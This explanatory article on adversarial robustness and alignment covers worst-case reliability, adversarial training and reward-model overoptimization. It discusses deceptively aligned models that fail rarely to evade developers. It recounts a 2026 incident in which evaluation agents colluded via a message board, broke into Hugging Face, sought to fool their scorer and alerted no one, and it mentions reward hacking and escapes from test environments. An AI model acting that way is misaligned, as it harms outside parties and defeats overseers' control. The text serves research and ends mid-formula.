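# Adversarial robustness as a precondition for alignment

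## Average-case and worst-case reliability

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep behaving as its designers intended on unfamiliar inputs, including inputs someone chose to make it fail. AI alignment is the problem of building systems that aim at what people intended. Some alignment researchers think alignment depends on robustness, since a system can behave well nearly all the time and still do irreversible harm once. Others think robustness is a secondary problem, or one that capable systems will largely solve for themselves.

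If an AI assistant passes 99.99% of its tests, and the tests resemble real use, it will fail about once in ten thousand uses. When the assistant recommends films, a failure is one bad suggestion, and the company can train on the complaint. When it is an agent, a model that takes actions through software, and has access to a power grid, a failure might open the wrong breaker. Retraining the model the next week would not help a hospital that had already lost its supply. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven partner agencies advise infrastructure operators that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control systems, because such models may not be reliable enough to make critical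 decisions on their own.

Average-case performance is how well a system does in expectation over the inputs it usually receives. Worst-case reliability means never, or almost never, failing badly on any input that could arise, including inputs chosen to cause failure. A score of 99.99% measures only average-case performance. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, make this point about the field's standard practice of training on one set of data and testing on another. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% score is less informative for a safety claim than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because the claim has to rule those cases out.

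In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can do irreversible harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe such settings using an average-case score for the task and a notion of catastrophic failure that must not occur even once in deployment.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines the opposite case in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In the formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, k is the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved.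 This shortfall grows more slowly than T, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. But the bound is useful only when ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. The film recommender meets this condition because the damage is a few dull evenings, but a single decision by the grid agent might do more damage than is tolerable in total.

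A situation can be low-stakes in this sense and still be unsafe. Christiano acknowledges that a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

The stakes also depend on how people use a model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect. The same agent is unacceptable if no one reviews its output.

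### Why ordinary training leaves rare failures in place

A developer starts with a loss function ℓ(θ, x), a number that is large when a model with parameters θ behaves badly on input x. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the expected loss:

L(θ) = Σₓ p(x) · ℓ(θ, x)

The expected loss weights each input x by p(x), its frequency in the training distribution. If a model fails completely, with a loss of 1, on a type of input that turns up once in a million, that failure adds 0.000001 to the expected loss, which is far too little to notice beside the model's ordinary errors.

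In practice the developer sees only a sample, not the full sum. A training set of 100,000 examples has roughly a 10% chance of containing even one input of this type. If it contains none, training provides no information about the failure, and raising the penalty for it changes nothing. The model's behaviour on these inputs then depends on how it generalizes from other examples. That behaviour is often sensible, but the training procedure doesn't check it, and a test set drawn from the same distribution will usually lack these inputs too.

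Kohli and colleagues, then at DeepMind, describe agents trained to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes, which on average matched human performance. Random sampling almost never turned up a maze with a high failure rate, but a deliberate search found such mazes, some of them surprisingly simple. The agents kept failing in them even after the researchers had removed many of the walls.

An adversarial example is an input chosen or built to make a model fail. The best-known ones are images. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, which a person cannot see, the classifier labels it a race car with the same confidence. Random noise of that size would be very unlikely to cause this error, so somebody has to use the model to calculate the change.

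### Judges and reward models

Many AI systems include a judge, which here means a learned model that scores, filters or oversees another model's behaviour. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences, and another model is then trained to get higher scores from it.

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make highly rated answers more likely.

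The preferences usually take the form of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common way to model these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

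P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training fits the scores so that these probabilities match the choices people made, again on average. The reward model learns from the answers in its data and has rare errors like any other model, while the language model it rates moves towards whatever scores well, including answers scored highly by mistake. Lambert therefore calls reward models proxies for the true objective. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes the usual result, in which training against a reward model improves answers by human standards at first but eventually makes them worse. RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a language model, but the other parts also commonly use judges of some kind.

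### The basic adversarial training loop

If ordinary sampling misses the failures, the obvious remedy is to go and look for them. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Christiano gave a general version in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which reduces to a loop:

1. Search for a situation in which the current model behaves catastrophically.
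2. Have a catastrophe detector, a person or program that recognizes behaviour that must never occur, label what the search found.
3. Add the confirmed failures to the training data with a penalty, and retrain.
4. Search again, now against the retrained model, and stop when the search comes back empty.

A catastrophe here is an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. Christiano's example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The detector should flag a case only if the decision was catastrophically bad and the situation was plausible and one the system should have been able to handle.

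If the search covered every possible situation and the model were a competent learner, the loop would provably end. The number of failures to correct would be at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of real episodes. But such a search takes exponential time, so Christiano replaces it with an adversary, a second model that plays the part of the environment and earns a reward each time it provokes a catastrophe. Before each real episode, the two models play a fixed number of games, and any game the adversary wins becomes training data. In effect, this minimizes the largest loss the adversary can find, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss.

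An adversary may find no failures in the games it is allowed to play even though some exist. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work alone.

The loop also needs a detector that works. Ziegler and colleagues, who ran a version of the loop at Redwood Research, assume that people can recognize a catastrophe in any output they examine but cannot examine every output after deployment. A developer might closely inspect tens of thousands of outputs during training, then face hundreds of millions in use. Assuming that people can recognize a catastrophe is reasonable for a short piece of text, but less so as systems take actions whose consequences people cannot follow. For powerful systems, Christiano proposes a detector that combines people and AI and is more competent than the model being trained.

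### Where worst-case inputs come from

Adversarial inputs sometimes come from an attacker. An attacker can keep trying prompts until a chatbot gives instructions it should refuse, or add text to a picture so that an image classifier labels it by the text instead of the object. The attacker needs only one input that works, and it matters little how rare that input is in ordinary use, because the attacker is deliberately searching for it.

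Models can also fail by chance, given enough use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

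An automated judge labelled the answers, and a count of requests with at least one flagged answer in 10,000 is sensitive to its mistakes. A false alarm once in every 10,000 answers would alone flag about 63% of requests. The same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, which suggests that false alarms do not explain most of the Llama result. A model that refuses a request today may therefore comply on a later attempt, and people query language models billions of times a day.

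Failures of this kind include extreme consumption of computing resources as well as harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concerns prompts that cause such consumption. These prompts are rare enough in ordinary use that average-case evaluation does not reveal them.

Worst-case inputs can also come from another model, or from a training process, that benefits from the error. In RLHF, for example, an answer that the reward model wrongly rates highly earns the language model the same reward as a good one. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that most alignment proposals share this weakness, because they rely on helper models to train or check the main one. The main model doesn't need a hostile aim, because the adversary can be a fairly simple optimization process, such as the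 algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. A helper that supplies the training signal is under constant optimization pressure, while a tool used once to inspect a finished model is under much less, although developers add some if they use its results to decide which training runs to abandon.

Halving a failure rate halves the expected number of chance failures, but it may barely slow a determined attacker or a long training run, because both keep searching until they find one of the remaining failures.

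### How robustness relates to alignment

A system can be robust or aligned without being both. Rabanser and colleagues warn, about their own reliability measures, that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intended. A system with exactly the right aim can also misread a doctored image and act on the mistake.

People dispute how closely robustness and alignment are linked, partly because they define alignment differently. Navaie defines it as keeping a system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values under worst-case and adversarial conditions, which makes robustness part of alignment by definition. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler instead separates the difficulty of judging a system's work correctly from the difficulty of avoiding catastrophes.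 Even a perfect training signal can leave a system that later fails on an input not included in training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats this as a central danger for advanced AI, since a model can perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input. It may be hard to tell from such a model's behaviour whether it made a mistake or was pursuing a different goal all along.

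The more substantial disagreement is over which systems have to be robust. FAR.AI worries most about the helpers, because a main model that exploits its helpers may end up with the wrong aims. FAR.AI argues that a finished system that is aligned but still open to attack would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and repair its weaknesses. That argument holds only if the early mistakes are small enough to survive, which is plausible for the film recommender but much less plausible for the grid.

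A reader's comment published with *Learning with catastrophes* questions whether developers need to train against catastrophes at all. The commenter thinks a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction from people, would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice even if it were not very capable. If so, most of the effort should go into corrigibility. But the agent would have to stay corrigible on every input it meets, including hostile ones, so this approach also requires worst-case reliability.

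## Why alignment might need worst-case reliability

Not every AI system needs worst-case reliability. A developer planning a system can decide by asking four questions, each of which comes from a separate argument:

1. Could a small number of bad decisions do harm that nobody can undo?
2. Will the system run so often that even very rare failures become likely?
3. Does training reward the system for scoring well with a learned judge?
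4. Could the model behave well in training for reasons that stop applying later?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, good average results are not enough, but the remedy depends on which question it is. For instance, if the only problem is a judge used in training, the judge has to be robust, but the finished system may not need to be.

### Irreversible harm

This argument assumes that a few decisions can do unacceptable harm, and that the harm happens before people can notice it and retrain the model. Christiano's low-stakes condition turns these assumptions into a rough calculation. Suppose a shop uses a model to set prices, the worst possible price loses £50 (ρ), and the model makes 2,000 decisions (k) before retraining takes effect. The most it can lose in that time is ρk, or £100,000, which a supermarket chain could absorb but a corner shop could not. If the model can also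 move money out of the company's accounts, the condition fails, because one decision could lose the whole balance.

Where the condition holds, *Low stakes alignment* explains why average behaviour is enough. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. If yₜ is the actual output and y*ₜ is what an aligned model would have chosen, the total shortfall is

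Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

No term can exceed ρ, and retraining on new data lowers later terms. The developer can therefore learn from situations as they arise, without having to foresee the dangerous ones. The proof covers only convex loss functions, which have no false low points where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, and Christiano gives only informal reasons for expecting a similar result from them.

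The condition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own retraining or seize resources from people. An agent that normally does trivial work could violate the condition if it has permission to edit its training data. Sometimes the easiest remedy is to remove such permissions.

### Rare failures at scale

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

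1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times in ten million, and its chance of completing them all without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in a billion. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses this accumulation of rare failures to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The argument applies to popular chatbots and to agents that run in thousands of copies. It is weak where each failure is minor and the operator can compensate those affected.

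Real failures are often not independent, because a model with a mistaken belief will repeat the mistake. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a model that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. Such a model makes 99 bad decisions on average before one is corrected, so a single mistake leads to about 100 bad decisions.

In Christiano's other, worse example, someone asks a model whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the training process repeats the question for each half of the range and tests whether the answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and repeats the check, until it reaches a single number that a person can verify. If the model wrongly treats 1 as prime, its answers about every range containing 1 are wrong but consistent with one another. Only a check that ends at 1 will expose the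 error, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000, so the model would give the wrong answer about 8,000 times, on average, before it was corrected.

### Judges used in training

This argument applies wherever the training signal comes from a judge with errors that training can find. That includes RLHF and, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, most proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. The danger also depends on how much information the main system can get about the judge. It might have only a rough description of the evaluation, be able to query the judge, or have full access to the judge's parameters.

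This problem remains even when the stakes are low. If a learned judge overrates sensational films, a recommender trained on its scores will drift towards recommending them, and retraining won't help while the same judge supplies the scores. By contrast, a classifier trained once on human labels has no learned judge to exploit, though it will still copy errors in the labels.

### Models that behave well only while it pays

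A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training but would act against its developers when it judged that it could do so safely. To do this, it must have an aim its developers did not intend, understand that behaving well in training protects that aim, and be able to tell or guess when circumstances have changed. A film recommender could not do this, but a capable agent that reasons about its own situation might.

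Christiano illustrates the idea with aliens who breed humans to solve problems, allowing one child for each problem solved. The humans might come to enjoy solving problems, but they would care about other things too. If they discovered what the aliens were using them for, some might give a wrong answer to escape. Breeding for correct answers would not have separated these people from the ones who simply liked the work.

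On AXRP, Ziegler described two ways such a model could get past its developers. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, or it could fail at random, but so rarely that a failure would probably not show up in training. Suppose developers inspect 50,000 outputs and the model later produces 300 million. If it fails once in ten million outputs, the developers have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure, and users should expect about 30 failures. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the model might instead steer events towards a situation that training never covered and fail only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would itself be unacceptable, and that overseers should detect and stop it.

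This argument depends partly on the risk that even a few failures could cause irreversible harm. If a few failures would do little damage, developers can use each betrayal as evidence to train against. Christiano expects continued selection to then favour a model that does its job honestly, if selection can find one.

### *Learning with catastrophes*

Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* turns the demand for no failures into a learning problem that can be solved in principle. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. An idealized oracle can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic. The transcript need not come from a real episode, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

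During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. Christiano therefore judges a learning algorithm by its probability of catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe happens. He compares the algorithm with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if a riskier policy would earn more.

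Before each episode, the developer runs the adversarial training loop on the agent, giving each catastrophic transcript a reward of −1. If the search covers every possible environment, the loop must end, because each such transcript records a mistake that a safe policy would not have made, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of such mistakes. This holds however common the dangerous situations are, which is the main advantage over ordinary training.

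There are too many possible environments to test an agent in all of them. If an agent receives 20 observations and each has ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. At a million runs per second, trying them all would take about three million years, and real tasks involve far more than 20 observations.

A game between the agent and an adversary replaces this search. The adversary chooses what the agent observes and gets a reward of +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other. The agent goes on to a real episode only after surviving a set number of games in a row. This replaces the guarantee with a hope that the real world won't produce a catastrophe if the adversary can't.

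Alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policy is safe in every environment. If the oracle judges only outcomes, an environment could produce a disaster whatever the agent did, and no policy would be safe. Developers would have to limit what the environment can do, or have the oracle judge whether the agent's actions would foreseeably cause harm. Shah thought the second option looked more like training an agent to be corrigible in every situation.

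Shah also suggested relying on corrigibility instead of training against catastrophes. Shah supported the research as extra assurance but thought corrigibility alone could be acceptable if worst-case training proved too difficult or expensive. Another commenter, Wei Dai, read Christiano as saying that an agent would need worst-case training to be corrigible.

### Three techniques and their limits

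In 2018 Christiano wrote that the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might prove impossible for "prosaic" AI, meaning systems built with ordinary machine learning. A powerful system will eventually meet situations unlike its training data. If a capable model pursues the wrong aim in some of those situations, and nobody can find them or rule them out, improving its average performance won't make it safe. Christiano considered only these malign failures, not simple incompetence, and hoped that developers could build an overseer much smarter than the model in training. Despite the difficulty, Christiano found no decisive obstacle to any of three techniques for improving worst-case performance.

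Adversarial training can fail because the search for failures stops too early. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only ten more. Developers could make the search easier by giving the adversary tools to read the model's internal workings or by letting it alter some of them directly. They could also count the adversary as successful if it gets the model to think in a way that might lead to catastrophe in another situation. However, an adversary with too much control could make any model fail.

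**Verification** is the attempt to prove that no input causes bad behaviour. Such proofs are very hard to produce for large models, and someone has to state precisely what "bad" means. Christiano suggests training models to be easier to verify, and using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer to define acceptable behaviour. Another suggestion is to let the adversary also use "attacks" that don't correspond to any real input. A proof that rules all of these out can be much shorter than the most obvious proof, which checks every input one by one and is impossibly long.

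**Transparency** means examining how a model reaches its outputs. Christiano argues that this should work better for malign failures than for ordinary mistakes. A model becomes intelligent only by using its abilities on the training data, so if it competently pursues the wrong aim, it must rely on parts that are active in training, where researchers can study them. But repeatedly training away the failures researchers can see is risky, because it may leave only the ones they can't understand. Christiano advises developers who are unsure of their methods to treat even one malign failure they find as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

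Shah doubted that any of these could provide a guarantee. An adversary has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Shah accepted that a well-equipped adversary might do this, but thought it would be very hard to know that it had. Transparency tools have the same weakness, since researchers can't be sure the tools show every failure. Shah also expected verification to need far more checks than training does. Christiano replied that it might not if the property were easy to satisfy and the task itself took most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the number of checks was not clearly an obstacle.

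Later theory supports Shah's doubt about whether we can know that a system is aligned. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. Such results concern the hardest cases, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may still be solvable. The results are a reason to restrict what a system can receive and do before trying to prove anything about it.

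### How the agenda developed

Christiano's early posts framed the problem as a search for dangerous inputs, and later projects looked for ways around the limits of that search. In 2019 Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposed training models against failure inputs that nobody can construct. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) separated preventing catastrophes from finding a good training objective. Redwood Research then tried adversarial training on a real language task, using a classifier meant to catch every injury in a story, and published the results in 2022. In 2024 researchers developed latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations instead of its input. That year the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, worked on estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample. By 2026 Angell and colleagues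 were estimating how likely open language models were to give rare harmful answers, and outside investigators were studying a serious incident at a leading AI company.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were not in public use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

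In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared software server, and about 1,200 of them did so. The report says that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

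Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this in its reasoning and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

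OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. A failure rate averaged over ordinary tasks would do little to predict how often agents fail in such a rare situation. The failures weren't independent either, since one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

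OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. In an earlier training run, an agent copied a hidden reference program into its answer and received a reward for it. Agents also probed their surroundings without authorization more often over part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This is only indirect evidence about learned judges, because the ExploitGym scorer was not one. The incident is even weaker evidence for deceptive alignment. The agents were trying to pass their assigned tasks, and METR found that they often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about deceiving people.

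The incident did not show irreversible harm either. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days later. Such a delay would matter a great deal if the damage could not be repaired.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the products' software and instructions cut their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This greatly improves the average, but a single agent's discovery had been enough to draw in hundreds of others.

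Some of the behaviour had appeared before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report, from May 2026, that documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and information for the report.

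## How training exploits a learned judge

A training scheme works as an attack on its own judge if it reinforces behavior that fools the judge. A developer can check for this by tracing one of the judge's mistakes through the process. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a confident but false answer. In RLHF, that score trains the language model to give similar answers more often. If the developer instead trains the model to copy expert answers and uses the reward model only after training, the mistake doesn't affect what the model learns.

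In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI compares alignment schemes by rating each on whether the main model could exploit its helper and whether it would gain anything by doing so. The ratings are subjective.

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
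| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reward models and scalable oversight are the most vulnerable because the model that helps people judge outputs supplies the training signal. In debate, for example, models argue before a judge and are rewarded for winning. Debate should help people notice tricks they would otherwise miss, but it does not protect against an argument that fools both the person and the overseeing model.

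Imitation learning only trains a model to match its demonstrations. The closest equivalent to exploitation is overfitting, where the model copies the demonstrations too closely, and FAR.AI considers that fairly harmless. But imitation limits the model to roughly human performance.

Iterated amplification tries to go further. A model that imitates people answers a hard question by sending smaller questions to copies of itself, and a new model then learns to imitate the combined result. The model may have information about its own weaknesses, hence the high rating for ability. But a question that confuses a copy would spoil the model's own answer, so the model has an incentive to avoid such questions. The error from one bad answer can still spread through the rest of the calculation.

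A model that aimed to fool an auditing tool would know only part of how the tool worked and could not practise against it. This protection weakens if a company adjusts the training and retests each time its model fails. Developers could hold back some tests until the end, but this helps only if they treat a failure as final.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a system can be optimized against a reward model before true quality falls. Having people rate every answer would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experiment treats the gold model's score as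 the true reward, which each proxy predicts imperfectly.

The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The distance from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σᵧ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

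Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimization, and log is the natural logarithm. The units are nats. At 4 nats, a typical answer from the optimized model is about 55 times as likely as it was at the start. For best-of-n selection, the distance depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these two formulas fit the gold score R:

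Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model scores zero. The constant a describes how fast true reward improves at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n selection. True reward is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples per question. With 22,000 samples, d would be about 3 and true reward would fall to 0.75. With 24 million, d would be about 4, and the answer the proxy scores highest would be no better on average than the model's first answer.

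The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), which with the same constants is about 20, or roughly 400 nats. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, partly because it can change the model in ways that affect neither score, so the more distant peak doesn't make it a hundred times safer. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

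Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true reward fell more slowly. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. True reward peaked at almost the same distance when a 6-billion-parameter language model replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

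The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The experiment leaves out errors that arise because people's choices do not always match what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

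The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods as to reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting model can be no more than

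σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit and may only exploit the proxy's errors. More data raises it very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40%.

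Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the predicted square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

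### Distance penalties and early stopping

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point, so that the model moves away only when the score improves by more than the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

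A strong enough penalty can prevent overoptimization, but Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that with a single reward model this required a penalty weight of 0.2, which made the final model substantially worse.

Penalties can fail altogether when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. Suppose that once in a billion answers, the starting model produces a worthless answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. If training raises the frequency of such answers to one in 10,000, the average score rises by 100, while the KL divergence from the starting model rises by only about 0.001 nats. The other 9,999 answers need not improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors allow arbitrarily high scores with almost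 no KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

A penalty can work when errors are light-tailed, but the proof also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They examined two open reward models, and most of their evidence pointed to light tails. If 1% of a model's outputs had been the highest-scoring text they could find, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain the overoptimization that researchers have seen so far. A developer worried about heavy tails in a future judge could cap its scores, which rules out this particular failure.

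Early stopping requires locating the peak, and the judge's own score can't show where it is because that score keeps rising. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward, and uses it to decide when to stop. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 rated the results of this method above those of a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) uses separate evaluation scores instead. In simulation, 98% of its alarms were correct and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs, but it has not been tested on real training data. Even a perfect detector can only keep the model at the peak, since going higher requires a better judge.

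### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too high should not also get inflated scores from the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared averaging the five scores with two more cautious rules. One took the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran versions in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

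With either cautious rule, best-of-n selection showed no overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples, and final performance was up to 75% better than with a single reward model. The plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A single reward model required a weight 20 times as large.

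These experiments used a gold model, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got more mixed results. They found that ensembles work better when each member is separately pretrained, meaning that it goes through its own first stage of learning from general text. In a summarization task with best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high.

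Some exploits worked on every member of an ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while under another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the members had all extended the same pattern too far, so their scores did not diverge.

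*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this difference mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average reward. Independent errors cancel out in that average, but a shared bias remains however many members the developer adds.

### Fresh human labels

A developer can also collect new labels on the answers the model gives now, retrain the judge and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds of labelling divide the total distance d equally, true reward should rise by

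b · d · log k

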